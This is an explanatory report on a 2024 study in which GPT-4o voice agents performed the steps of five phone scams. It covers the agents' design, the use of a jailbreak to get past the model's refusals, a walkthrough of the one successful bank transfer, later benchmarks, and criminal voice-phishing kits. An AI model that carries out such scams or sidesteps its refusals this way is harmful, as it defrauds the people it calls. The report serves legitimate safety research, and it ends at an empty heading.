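# The 2024 University of Illinois study of GPT-4o voice agents and phone scams

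## What the study claimed and what made it possible

In October 2024 Richard Fang, Dylan Bowman and Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) reported that AI programs able to hold a spoken conversation could carry out the steps of five common phone scams without a human operator. The programs, which ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, reached the scam's goal in 36% of runs. The person playing the victim cooperated in every run, so this figure measures how often the software completed the steps, not how often a real person would have fallen for the call.

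### How a phone scam works

Voice phishing, or vishing, means using a phone call to trick someone into giving up money, credentials or other sensitive information. A typical case is the fake bank call, the first warning sign listed in the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Consumer Alert Telemarketing Scams*. The caller claims to work for the person's bank or credit card company, says someone has broken into the account, and asks for identifying and financial details, supposedly to protect it.

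A caller like this has two jobs. The first is to persuade the victim that the bank is calling, that the danger is real, and that there is no time to hang up and ring the bank back. The second is to carry out the theft while the victim is still on the line. The caller uses the victim's login details to sign in to the bank's website. The bank may then send the victim a two-factor code, a one-time code that serves as a second proof of identity. The caller has to get that code from the victim and enter it before it expires, then find the transfer page and move the money.

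Scams vary a good deal in how much of the work the caller does and how much the victim does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which polices consumer fraud in the United States, reports that some of the costliest impersonation scams start with a fake security alert and end with people moving their own money to "protect" it. In these scams the victim makes the transfer and the scammer only needs to be believed, so software that can fill in web forms adds little. It matters more when the caller has to operate a website while keeping a conversation going, which is the sort of task that Fang, Bowman and Kang gave their programs.

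The three researchers described the scale of the problem with figures from the D.C. attorney general's page, which says phone scams target up to 17.6 million Americans a year and cost them as much as $40 billion. The page gives no source or year for either number. Both also appear in an undated leaflet from the same office, issued under the name of Karl Racine, who left in January 2023, so they were not new in 2024.

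The 17.6 million figure probably comes from a 2014 poll. According to BGR's *Phone Scams Cost Americans $8.6 Billion Last Year* (2014), the polling firm Harris, working for the call-blocking company Truecaller, estimated that 17.6 million Americans had lost money to phone scams in the previous twelve months. If so, the figure counts only people who lost money, a much smaller group than everyone scammers called. The poll also put the average loss at $488.80 and the total at $8.6 billion, about a fifth of the $40 billion now cited with the 17.6 million figure.

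The $40 billion is harder to trace. Congress put the same sum in the findings of a 1994 law, which are still in the U.S. Code's *Telemarketing and Consumer Fraud and Abuse Prevention* chapter. Truecaller estimated a similar sum, $39.5 billion, in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *$39.5 billion lost to phone scams in last year*. Either could be the source. The two figures on the D.C. page would together imply a loss of about $2,270 per person, more than four times the average in the 2014 poll, so they most likely come from different sources and different years.

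Other estimates have clearer dates, but they also disagree. Truecaller's *U.S. Spam and Scam Report 2024* (2024) reports that 56 million Americans lost $25.4 billion to phone scams in a year, though the company has an interest in the subject because it sells protection against such calls. Losses reported to the authorities are lower. The FTC counted $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams in 2025, by phone and every other channel, and about $16 billion for fraud of all kinds. But most victims never file a report. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026), the agency estimated fraud losses for a single year at $196 billion, including unreported losses, while consumers reported $12.5 billion for 2024.

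Phone calls are also only one of several ways scammers reach people. Among people who reported fraud to the FTC in 2024, email was the most common contact method and phone calls were second. In 2025, text messages were the most common, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress. The UIUC results don't depend on which estimate is right. The researchers needed the numbers only to show that phone scams are a large problem, which is true under any of these estimates.

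### Voice agents and the Realtime API

A voice agent is a language model that holds a spoken conversation and can also use software tools. In the UIUC study the tool was a web browser. A language model by itself only produces output, so a developer has to write a program around it. The program gives the model a list of functions, such as opening a web page or filling in a field. When the model's output contains a request for one of these functions, the program runs it and returns the result so the model can continue. Developers call this function calling. Each use of a browser function counts as one action, and a scam that involves a login, a code and a transfer takes many actions.

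Before October 2024, a developer who wanted to build a voice agent had to chain three models together. A speech recognition model turned the caller's words into text, a text model worked out a reply, and a speech synthesis model read it aloud (OpenAI, *Introducing the Realtime API*, 2024). Each handover added delay, and the text model couldn't use the speaker's emotion, emphasis or accent because the transcript left them out. Albergotti's *New OpenAI update brings advanced voice features to any app* (2024) noted that apps of this type had been around for well over a year and were often slow and glitchy. A pause before every answer would presumably be a bigger problem for a scammer than for a customer service line, because it gives the victim a reason to wonder who is speaking.

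The Realtime API, which OpenAI opened to developers in public beta on 1 October 2024, replaced the chain with a single model. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another.) The developer's program keeps a connection to GPT-4o open and sends it the person's speech as they talk, and GPT-4o streams speech back. The API also handles interruptions, so a person can cut in mid-sentence as on an ordinary call. Through function calling, the model can request actions within the same session. OpenAI gave the example of a voice assistant that places an order for a customer. This feature matters most for a phone scam because the model that receives the code the victim reads out can also request the action that enters it.

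OpenAI showed reporters a harmless version the day before the launch. Romain Huet, its head of developer experience, asked the agent on a made-up travel website to call a fictional chocolate shop in San Francisco and place an order. The call went to Huet's own phone, and Huet took the order, playing a shop employee. Albergotti reported that giving the agent a phone line was as simple as connecting it to Twilio, a company that links software to the telephone network. The UIUC experiment three weeks later was set up in much the same way. An agent had a task and some tools, and the person at the other end knew what was going on and played along. Huet's call showed that the agent could complete an order, but not whether a real shop assistant would have stayed on the line.

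The Realtime API removed delay and much of the assembly work, but a determined developer could already have connected a browser to the older chain of models. Every agent in the study ran on GPT-4o, so the results do not measure how much the interface itself contributed. The study also tested an early version of the product. OpenAI ended the beta in August 2025, adding a more advanced speech model and built-in support for phone calls (*Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents*, 2025). In May 2026 the company added GPT-Realtime-2. The software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI advertised it as its first voice model with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning".

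### The paper and its claim

On 21 October 2024, less than three weeks after the Realtime API became available, Fang, Bowman and Kang posted a short preprint, *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, on arXiv, a public server where researchers share papers before formal publication. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker with a long-standing programme on risks from AI, funded the work. The study continued a line of research at UIUC that included two earlier 2024 papers by Fang, Bindu and colleagues. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* reported in February that agents running on GPT-4 could break into test websites, and *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* reported in April that they could exploit publicly known flaws in real software.

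The new paper's claim is narrow. Its three authors wrote that voice agents "can perform the actions necessary to perform common scams". These actions make up the execution half of the call, such as opening the page, entering the password and the code, and sending the money. A scam also needs somebody who believes the caller, and the researchers supplied that person in advance. They called the scams "common" because they took them from a government list of frequent ones. The title leaves out "the actions necessary", so anyone who reads only the title will take away a bigger claim than the experiment supports. The subheading of Biometric Update's *Is deepfake detection software ready for voice-enabled AI agents?* broadened the claim further, to agents "able to perform most common scams", although the study covered only five.

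The researchers did not test whether a voice agent could persuade a real victim. Bitdefender, a security company, correctly noted in its write-up that they had not focused on convincing victims that the call was legitimate. Other outlets were less careful. TechRadar's *Experts warn some ChatGPT models can be hacked to launch deepfake scams* opened with the claim that getting scammed by a chatbot was no longer science fiction, and its subheading suggested that the tax official on the reader's phone might have been a bot. The word "deepfake" in the headline is also misleading because it usually refers to a fabricated likeness of a real person, whereas the Realtime API at its launch used one of six preset voices.

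The study did not test human scammers, so its 36% success rate cannot show whether the agents did better or worse than people. *They're Alive*, a post on the fraud professionals' blog Frank on Fraud, nonetheless claimed in its headline that AI scam bots "Beat Human Fraudsters", and said in its text that the agents were probably more successful than the typical scammer. The post also called the preprint peer-reviewed and counted seven scams. A success rate from real calls would not be comparable with the study's, because it would include people who hang up in the first ten seconds, which nobody did in the UIUC runs. A Tech Monitor subheading said the model "excels at scamming in simulated environment", which overstates the result, since the system failed in nearly two out of three runs.

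The paper also does not cover whether criminals had begun to use such agents by October 2024. After describing the UIUC tests, PaymentsJournal moved on to deepfakes and text-to-speech tools and stated that criminals "are using these tools to perpetrate scams on a much larger scale". That may well be true of synthetic voices in general, but the UIUC tests are not evidence for it, because the researchers built the agents themselves and used them on their own volunteer. The FBI first counted AI-related scams separately in its report for 2025, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The methods the FBI described include fake social media profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents, so the total does not measure how many calls autonomous voice agents made.

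### Why the authors published, and what they held back

The authors addressed the risk that their paper could help scammers. In a blog post quoted by Biometric Update, Kang described voice agents as having "the potential for dual-use". The abilities that let an agent handle a customer service call are also useful to a scammer. The authors regarded their results as a lower bound. They expected better models and browser tools to produce agents that are "even more capable and convincing", and they wanted research on protecting potential victims to start before that happened. They had no data on persuasion, so their forecast that agents will grow more convincing is a guess. Their forecast about capability was safer, given how fast the models were improving.

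The researchers published their results and an outline of the method but withheld the code. They had explained their reasoning in their February paper on hacking websites, where Fang and colleagues wrote that security researchers commonly describe an attack in general terms without releasing the code or detailed instructions, so that others can put defences in place first. The group judged that the harm from a full public release would outweigh the benefit, and it told OpenAI of its findings before publication.

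Because the code was kept private as a precaution, outsiders cannot rerun the voice study's agents or check how much the instructions helped them, and have to rely on the researchers' own account of the runs. The safety benefit is less clear. The code for the group's April agent was 91 lines long, and if a voice agent is nearly as simple to build, keeping the code private mostly stops people who could not have written it themselves.

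## The experiment and its results

### How the researchers set up the test

The voice agents took 1,051 lines of code, far more than the group's April hacking agent, but most of it handled live audio. Fang, Bowman and Kang describe an otherwise simple design in which each agent consisted of GPT-4o, five browser functions and a short set of instructions. The functions were reading a page's underlying code, opening an address, clicking, filling in a field and running a script, and none was specific to a bank or an email service. Only the instructions changed from scam to scam, and they averaged 232 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 170 words. The researchers also used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, because GPT-4o sometimes would not handle login details.

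The researchers listed seven scams from a page by the Texas attorney general and tested five. They left out the theft of bank login details and a plain gift card scam because both took fewer actions than scams already in the test. If those two are easier, including them would probably have raised the overall completion rate. The researchers also wrote that their agents could perform all seven scams, but this is an inference for the two they didn't test.

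The researchers ran each scam five times, always with a cooperative victim. They counted a run as a success only if the agent reached the scam's end state on a real service, which they checked by hand. For the bank transfer, money had to move out of a Bank of America account. The other services were Gmail, Instagram, Google Play and MyMonero, an online wallet for the cryptocurrency Monero. Using live services makes the successes more convincing, since a mock bank page might have lacked the long, awkward forms that gave the agents trouble. The standard was lower for Gmail and Instagram, where a successful login was enough, although the researchers' list describes those scams as stealing the credentials and then taking data from the account.

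### Results

The agents completed nine of the 25 runs.

| Scam | Successful runs | Completion rate | Actions | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail credentials | 3 of 5 | 60% | 5 | 112 | $0.28 |
| Instagram credentials | 2 of 5 | 40% | 4 | 77 | $0.19 |
| Crypto transfer (MyMonero) | 2 of 5 | 40% | 16 | 122 | $0.12 |
| Bank transfer (Bank of America) | 1 of 5 | 20% | 26 | 183 | $2.51 |
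| Tax-office impostor, gift card (Google Play) | 1 of 5 | 20% | 13 | 86 | $0.17 |

The actions, times and costs cover successful runs only. The bank transfer and the tax-office scam succeeded once each, so their figures each come from a single call. The Gmail scam took 112 seconds for five actions, while the tax-office scam took 86 seconds for 13. This suggests that browsing was not always the slow part, and most of a Gmail call was presumably conversation.

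### The successful bank transfer

The researchers published a redacted record of the one bank transfer that worked. The agent posed as a bank employee who had noticed unusual activity on the account and asked for the username and password. The victim hesitated once and then gave both. The agent took six actions to open the bank's login page and sign in. It then asked for the two-factor code, which the victim read out.

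The agent then took another 20 actions to enter the code, find the transfer page, pick a recipient, fill in the amount and date, and submit the form. Five of these actions failed: one search for the recipient, two attempts at the amount, one click to advance the form, and one attempt at the date. The agent retried each failed step. The whole call lasted 183 seconds.

The retries were essential. Fifteen of the 20 actions worked, or 75%. At that rate, an agent that needed 15 actions in a row to work and could not retry would succeed about 1% of the time. This is a rough calculation, because some fields are much harder than others. With retries, an agent that often fails at individual steps can still finish a long task, provided it can tell when a step has failed and the victim stays on the line while it tries again.

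### How much the 36% can support

The paper gives no margin of error for its success rate, so we calculated 95% intervals using the standard exact method. For nine successes in 25 runs, the interval is about 18% to 57%, so the result is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere in that range. The intervals for single scams are so wide that they rule out very little. One success in five is compatible with anything from about 0.5% to 72%, and three in five with anything from about 15% to 95%.

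The table therefore doesn't establish which scams are easier for the agents. The Gmail scam had the most successes, with three, and the bank transfer had among the fewest, with one. But if the two scams had the same true completion rate and produced four successes between them in ten runs, chance alone would give a gap at least this large about half the time. The researchers suggest that harder scams succeed less often, which is plausible. The bank transfer record supports this, but the completion rates add little evidence.

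Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they treat every run as an independent trial. If the researchers used the same account and password in all five runs of a scam, a password that GPT-4o tended to mishear would have made all five more likely to fail. The 36% also depends on the choice of scams, because it is an average that weights five scams equally. A scammer who ran only the Gmail one would have a different chance of success.

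None of this affects the paper's central claim that voice agents *can* perform these actions. That claim needs only one success on each scam, and the researchers recorded at least one for each. The 36% figure is much less reliable as an estimate of how often the agents would succeed, even with victims this cooperative.

### What a success cost

The researchers put the average cost of a successful scam at under $0.75. The five costs in their table average $0.65, or $0.46 if each successful run counts equally. Both averages leave out the 16 failed runs, which a scammer would also have to pay for.

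The researchers did not publish the cost of failed runs. If a failed run cost as much as a successful one, all 25 runs cost $16.35, or about $1.82 per success. On the same assumption, the cost per success was $12.55 for the bank transfer (one success in five runs), $0.85 for the tax-office scam, just under $0.50 each for the Gmail and Instagram scams, and $0.30 for the crypto transfer. These are our own calculations, and the assumption could be wrong in either direction. A call that ends when the agent mishears a Gmail password is probably short and cheap. A call that gets stuck on the bank's pages could cost more than a successful one, because most of the $2.51 cost of a successful bank transfer came from feeding the text of those long pages to the model.

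Even $12.55 is small compared with what a bank account might hold, but that is the cost when the victim always cooperates, and it leaves out calls to people who hang up.

The $0.75 was the paper's upper limit for the average cost across all five scams, including the expensive bank transfer. The other four scams cost between $0.12 and $0.28. Some press reports misread the figure. Tech Monitor gave it as the average cost of "simple attempts", with $2.51 for more complex ones, and TechRadar gave a range of about $0.75 to $2.51 per successful attempt.

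### Why runs failed

Fang and colleagues name two causes of failure. For many of the scams, most failures came from GPT-4o mishearing the victim. In the Gmail scam, for example, it got the username or password wrong but carried out the remaining actions correctly. In the bank transfer, the complicated website caused errors in the actions themselves. The researchers did not report how many of the 16 failures were due to each cause.

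Passwords are hard to take down by ear because every character has to be right, and a listener can't guess a missed character in a random password from context, as they often can with a missed word in a sentence. If an agent heard each character correctly 95% of the time, it would get a whole 12-character password right in about 54% of attempts. At 99% per character, it would do so in about 89%. A small improvement in hearing could therefore raise the completion rate a lot, if the agents also got the other steps right.

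### Whether the results are a lower bound

The researchers called their results a lower bound because they expected later agents to do better. They did not mean that the true completion rate of the 2024 agents was at least 36%. They thought better browser tools would help, since their own agents had to work through small, fiddly actions. The forecast does not account for whether later models would refuse to take part.

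#### Browsing

The forecast has held up well for browsing. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) lists results from WebRetriever, a benchmark in which agents find information on live websites. Three agents running on GPT-4o succeeded on 6% to 11% of tasks, compared with 47% for an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents also used different browser software, so the model may not account for the whole gap.

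Han's own agent took part four times in a competition based on WebRetriever, using the same Claude model each time, and its score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100. Han attributes the gain, apart from run-to-run variation, to changes in the code between the model and the browser. Early versions clicked in the wrong place, could not operate some drop-down menus and typed text that never reached the field. The UIUC agents read page code and Han's worked from screenshots, so the faults were not identical, but both had trouble with ordinary web forms. The result supports the UIUC researchers' expectation that better tools would help even without a better model.

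Scores on other browser tests are now high too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, a set of 812 tasks on websites hosted for testing, and 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web. The open-weight model Kimi K3 scores 71.6% on WebArena-Verified in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026). Four models using the same browser software completed 70% to 79% of the tasks in *WebPageBench* (2026), which varies how page controls are built. Agents that still fail a fifth or more of such tasks could well have trouble with a bank's transfer form, though probably less often than GPT-4o did.

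Speed is a separate problem, because a scam caller has to finish while the victim waits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Those tasks may be far longer than a bank transfer, but a high score without a tight time limit is weak evidence that a model could complete a scam during a three-minute phone call.

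#### Hearing names, passwords and codes

The evidence on speech is more mixed. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its gpt-realtime model scored 66.5% on a spoken test of function calling, up from 49.7% for its December 2024 model. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced that GPT-Realtime-2 could keep four times as much material in context during a session and recover better when something went wrong. Both changes would help with long bank pages and failed steps, but neither shows how well a model takes down a password.

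Ray and Barres (2026) ran the test closest to the UIUC set-up in *τ-Elicitation*. A voice agent calls a simulated person to collect a missing detail, such as a name, email address or code. The person cooperates fully, spells the value when asked and corrects mistakes. GPT-Realtime-2, at its highest reasoning setting, recorded the exact value in 44.5% of ordinary calls. A text agent passed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty is in hearing the value and correcting errors, not in understanding the task.

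Ray and Barres ran each task under ordinary, noisy and interrupted conditions. Across all the systems combined, agents got the value right in all three conditions for 47% of phone numbers, 25% of codes and 8% of email addresses. A short numeric two-factor code is probably closer to a phone number, while usernames and passwords are more like the two harder types. Stricter instructions for checking values raised GPT-Realtime-2's result in ordinary calls to about 75%. How an agent conducts the call can therefore matter a great deal, and the UIUC completion rates may partly reflect the researchers' short instructions.

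Two other benchmarks support this. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) found that voice agents completed 31% to 51% of customer service tasks with clear audio, compared with 85% for GPT-5 working in text. Reviewers of failed calls found that the main obstacle was verifying the caller's identity, because agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out. In *DuplexWorld*, Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-Realtime-2.1, the best of five systems, had a 10.4% error rate on credentials spoken over a simulated phone line. It completed only 20% of the banking tasks. The match with the UIUC bank transfer rate is a coincidence, because the agent in these tasks acted as bank staff and had rules to look up.

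In *EVA-Bench* (2026), however, GPT-Realtime-1.5, an older model than the ones Ray and Barres tested, verified callers in about 93% of clean runs. Part of the difference may come from the test material, since Ray and Barres deliberately made half of their values hard. The type of system also matters. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), two set-ups that relied on a separate speech recogniser made 3.3 and 4.1 times as many errors per word as the voice system GPT-Live, and often lost the "five hundred" from a spoken price.

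None of these speech benchmarks reports a result for the GPT-4o voice model of October 2024, so they cannot show how much hearing has improved since the study. But they show that mishearing, the more common cause of failure in many of the UIUC scams, was still a serious problem in 2026. With the same cooperative victim, a current voice agent would probably succeed more than 36% of the time, mainly because it would handle websites better, but nobody appears to have measured this.

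#### No known rerun

No rerun of the five scams on a newer model appears to have been published. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive synthetic voices in scam calls, discusses two of the most similar systems, though neither repeats the UIUC test. ViKing, by Figueiredo and colleagues, is a phone system that tries to extract sensitive information from people, and Badhe's ScamAgent conducts manipulative conversations over many turns. Without the original code, other researchers would have to build their own agents before repeating the test. A higher completion rate could then come from better browser software as well as from a better model, as Han's four competition scores suggest. Separating the two effects would require running GPT-4o again on the new software.

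## Whether such agents can deceive people, and at what cost

The UIUC experiment showed that voice agents can complete the steps of a scam. They pose a real threat only if enough people believe them and hand over a password or code, and if the calls bring in more money than they cost. Otherwise, scammers have little reason to use them.

Fang and colleagues did not test whether their agents could persuade people, which they listed as a major limitation. They cited a 2024 trial by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, to suggest that persuasion would not be much of an obstacle. In it, 820 people held short written debates on set topics, some with another person and some with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were about 82% higher than in debates between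 two people. Without those details, its advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

The debate trial is weak evidence about scams. A debater asks only for a change of opinion, which carries no risk, and both sides know they are in a debate, while a scam caller has to get the victim to accept a false identity and then do something risky. The victim can also hang up, whereas people in the trial had signed up for the whole exchange. Two other studies are more relevant because they presented people with scam calls that used AI voices.

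### ViKing: 240 people in a staged office

In *Sounds Vishy*, first posted in 2024, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested the half of the scam that the UIUC researchers left out. They measured how often their automated caller, ViKing, could get sensitive information out of people. ViKing used the older chain of separate models, with GPT-4 Turbo writing its replies, and had no browser.

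The researchers recruited 240 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and asked them to play a secretary at a fictional company. Each participant had a sheet of company information and took three phone calls. Two callers made harmless requests. The third tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number. The participants did not know that the callers were AI or that one of the calls was malicious.

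ViKing got the information from 124 of the 240 people, or 52%. The rate depended heavily on what the researchers had told them beforehand. The researchers used four groups of 60, each with a stronger warning than the last, and 20 people in each group faced each of the three requests.

| Warning before the calls | Phone number | Social Security number | Password | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 70% | 77% |
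| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 85% | 50% | 40% | 58% |
| The same, with examples of what to protect | 40% | 40% | 35% | 38% |
| The same, with a video and news of earlier phone attacks on the company | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% |

The general warning did much to protect passwords but almost nothing to protect the phone number, perhaps because people did not think of a phone number as confidential until they saw it on a list. The video and the news of earlier attacks added little protection. Each figure for a single request comes from only 20 people, so differences of five or ten points are not meaningful, but the overall fall from 77% to 33% is far too large to be chance.

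Of the 116 people who withheld the information, 48 offered to transfer the call or asked the caller to send an email instead of refusing outright. This is similar to the usual advice to hang up and call the bank back, and it worked without anyone having to decide whether the caller was honest.

Sounding human mattered less than one might expect. After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had suspected it from the start or after a few exchanges. Hindsight probably inflates that figure, but if it is accurate, at least 81 of the 240 people both suspected a machine and gave it what it asked for. Many companies use automated callers, so a synthetic voice alone does not indicate fraud.

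The researchers also compared ViKing with a professional ethical hacker, someone companies pay to test their defences. The hacker phoned 20 people who had received the strongest warning and asked for their Social Security numbers. Ten gave them, compared with eight of the 20 people ViKing had called under the same conditions. Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that ViKing can perform comparably to a professional, but 20 people per group is too few to support that conclusion. The results could easily look the same if the professional were much better than ViKing, or somewhat worse.

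Role-play does measure behaviour to some extent, since people who had just heard a warning read a password out to a stranger, and it is a reasonable way to compare warnings. But the percentages are a poor guide to real calls. The password belonged to a fictional company, and participants lost nothing by giving it away. Their role was to help callers, and the researchers rejected people who did not finish all three calls. All of this probably increased disclosure. Other factors may have reduced it, since few real victims get a warning minutes before a call, and a threat to a fictional employer's data is less frightening than a threat to one's own savings. The researchers say their results do not carry over directly to the real world.

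### A survey of 4,100 adults

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a single call and asked, among other things, whether they would do what the caller wanted. The calls covered five scams: a Mastercard security alert, a Gmail support call, a donation request, a call from the police about a grandmother, and a call from a sister in distress. Six AI voice systems, including OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, supplied the voices, and the researchers recorded human versions for comparison.

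The overall compliance rate was 16.5%, counting both people who said they would comply and those who were unsure. The sister's call, which used a cloned voice, had the highest rate at 36.1%. The Mastercard call had one of the lowest rates, and the Gmail call's rate was not significantly higher. The odds of compliance were about three times as high for the donation and grandmother calls as for the Mastercard call, and 5.33 times as high for the sister's call. If that last ratio is not adjusted for other factors, the compliance rate for the Mastercard call was roughly 10%.

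Participants who found a caller persuasive were the most likely to say they would comply, whether or not they thought the voice was AI. Heiding and colleagues take this to mean that the content and delivery of the message matter more than a perfect voice, which fits the ViKing result. But the same people gave both answers about the same recording. Someone who has decided to comply is likely to call the caller persuasive, so the link does not show which judgment came first.

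Listeners also struggled to tell AI callers from human ones. They were right about 70% of the time in the voice conditions, but they recognised human recordings as human only 24% to 46% of the time. They seem to have suspected most voices of being AI, and were often right because most of the voices were AI.

A survey like this can rank scams and voices, because every participant faced the same artificial situation and the researchers assigned the calls at random, but it cannot show how many people would pay. Participants listened to somebody else's call, so they were under no time pressure and no caller answered their objections. In the sister scenario, they presumably had to imagine that a stranger's voice belonged to their own sister. People may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they would fall for a scam. The true rate could therefore be higher than 16.5%, although that figure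 includes "unsure" answers, which tend to make it too high.

Real behaviour is easier to measure by email. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) counted clicks instead of asking about intentions. Personalised messages written by AI got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same share as messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam-like messages. The 54% does not transfer to phone calls, because clicking a link is a much smaller step than reading out a bank password, but the tie with human experts is informative. AI may do better than people in longer text conversations. In the romance-scam experiment of Gressel and colleagues, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2026), 46% of participants complied with a request from a language model, compared with 18% for human operators.

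### Why the two rates cannot simply be multiplied

Combining the survey with the UIUC experiment gives a tentative estimate. If 16.5% of people who answer would go along with the caller, and the agent completes the scam in 36% of those cases, the scam would succeed in about 6% of answered calls, or one in 17. That would be a very high rate for a system that can make calls all day.

The calculation is useful only as an illustration, because the two percentages describe different scams. Only the Gmail call appears in both studies, though the Mastercard call roughly matches the UIUC bank transfer. The sister, grandmother and donation calls raised the survey's average, but the 36% does not apply to them because the victim normally sends the money in such scams. People in the survey least trusted the scams that do need a browser. For a bank call, multiplying a 10% compliance rate by the UIUC completion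 rate of 20% would give about 2%, and that 20% is based on one success in five runs.

Banks would reduce the figure further, because they may block a login from an unfamiliar device, hold a payment to a new recipient or phone the customer. The UIUC transfer went through on a real account, but one transfer by cooperative account holders is little evidence of how often a bank would stop a series of thefts.

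Multiplying also assumes that a victim who goes along at first will stay on the line through every failed step. ViKing's successful scam calls lasted 92 seconds on average and its unsuccessful ones about 127, perhaps partly because ViKing kept trying when people resisted. Still, the UIUC bank transfer took about twice as long as ViKing's successful calls, which would have given a real customer plenty of time to become suspicious.

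### What a call costs and what it earns

A ViKing scam call cost only about $0.39. Counting failed calls, each success cost between $0.50 with unwarned participants and $1.16 with the most strongly warned. These figures come from dividing the cost per call by the success rates; the published paper's conclusion gives a slightly lower range. The UIUC figure is similar, at under $0.75 excluding failed runs, but the two studies defined success differently. A success for ViKing was obtaining a piece of information, which a criminal would still have to turn into money.

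Heiding and colleagues estimated that callers would earn less than the cost per call suggests. A human caller on US wages would lose about $27 an hour. Three of the six AI systems, including OpenAI's, would also lose money, while Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs would make between $1 and $3 an hour.

These profits are small enough for minor changes to matter. At ViKing's rates, an hour of talk costs about $13, most of it for speech synthesis, so a 25% price cut would save as much as the best hourly profit in the survey. A slightly lower compliance rate could eliminate the profit. The finding that OpenAI's voice lost money therefore depends on prices and success rates at the time of the study, and it offers little lasting protection.

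Building the system also has a cost, which the researchers put at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. Earning that back would take 226 days of non-stop calling with the ElevenLabs system and 655 days with the Sesame system. Those periods match the hourly profits only if the scammer runs one line. With 30 lines at the same profit per line, a scammer would recover the money in about eight days with ElevenLabs and 22 with Sesame. Automation's real advantage is that a scammer can add lines without paying another wage for each one, as they would with human callers.

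The comparison with US wages makes AI callers look more competitive than they are, however, because scammers can hire people in countries where pay is far lower. Heiding acknowledged in an online comment that a worker in the Philippines earning about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expected that to change in the coming years. On these estimates, the third premise holds only in part, because automated calls can be profitable but were not yet more profitable for a criminal who already has a cheap call centre.

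### What criminals have done since

Some criminals evidently think the technology is worth selling. In April 2026 the email security company Abnormal AI described ATHR, a platform that its sellers offered on cybercrime networks for $4,000 plus 10% of the profits. According to Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026), the platform sends a fake security alert with a phone number, and when the target calls, a human or an AI agent answers and tries to obtain a verification code. Fake login pages collect the password.

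ATHR's agent has an easier task than the UIUC agents. The target makes the call, so the agent mostly talks to people who already believe the alert. The target also types the password, which avoids the mishearing that caused many of the UIUC runs to fail. A criminal service can therefore work around a voice agent's weaknesses without a better model.

Abnormal AI published screenshots of the product, including a dashboard with 243 interactions and 12 active sessions, but these don't show how well it works. Neither figure is a count of victims, and a seller's dashboard may contain test data. Abnormal AI documented no losses and no completed theft by the AI agent. It also sells defences against this kind of attack, which gives it a reason to stress the danger.

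The evidence of harm is better for Balonx, a phishing kit that its operator rents out by the week to people who target customers of more than 20 Mexican financial institutions. The security company Group-IB reported in August 2026 that the kit had collected the credentials and financial information of more than 1,100 users since October 2025. Group-IB's analysts could see this because the developers had exposed their code repositories. The kit's customers stole this information through fake bank pages, often with a human operator directing the session.

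Balonx also has a separate module for automated calls, CallFlow, in which an AI voice plays a bank employee. Group-IB reported that the module used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write the caller's lines, OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe the victim's, and a voice from ElevenLabs. This is again the older chain of models, which does not need the Realtime API. The analysts found a list of phone numbers and campaigns aimed at several banks, which suggests that the criminals were at least preparing to make real calls. They did not connect any of the 1,100 victims to CallFlow, and they described the module as still in active development.

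Some of Group-IB's other statements go further than its evidence. It wrote that most victims could not tell the AI caller from a human, but it reported no test of this, and most of ViKing's participants said they had noticed the caller was an AI. It also wrote that one operator could run hundreds of calls at once, but the default set-up it described handles 30. Its estimate of about $99,000 in earnings appears to be the seller's rental income, not bank customers' losses, since it equals 12 subscribers paying the basic weekly price for 48 weeks.

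National statistics do not show how much money scammers have stolen using voice agents. The FBI counted $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses that PPC Land cites from the bureau's report. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and the bureau warned that its AI figures could be too low. The AI-related total covers far more than voice calls and depends on what victims noticed. A victim completely fooled by a voice agent would have no reason to mention AI, while some people who reported an AI voice may have been talking to a human, given how often listeners in the survey made that mistake.

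## OpenAI's safeguards and its response

Every call from a voice agent built on the Realtime API passes through OpenAI's servers, which gives the company several ways to stop scams. It can train the model to refuse to help with scams, limit the voices available, forbid fraud in its usage policies, and monitor accounts for abuse. All four safeguards were in place when Fang, Bowman and Kang ran their tests in October 2024.

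### What each safeguard could have done

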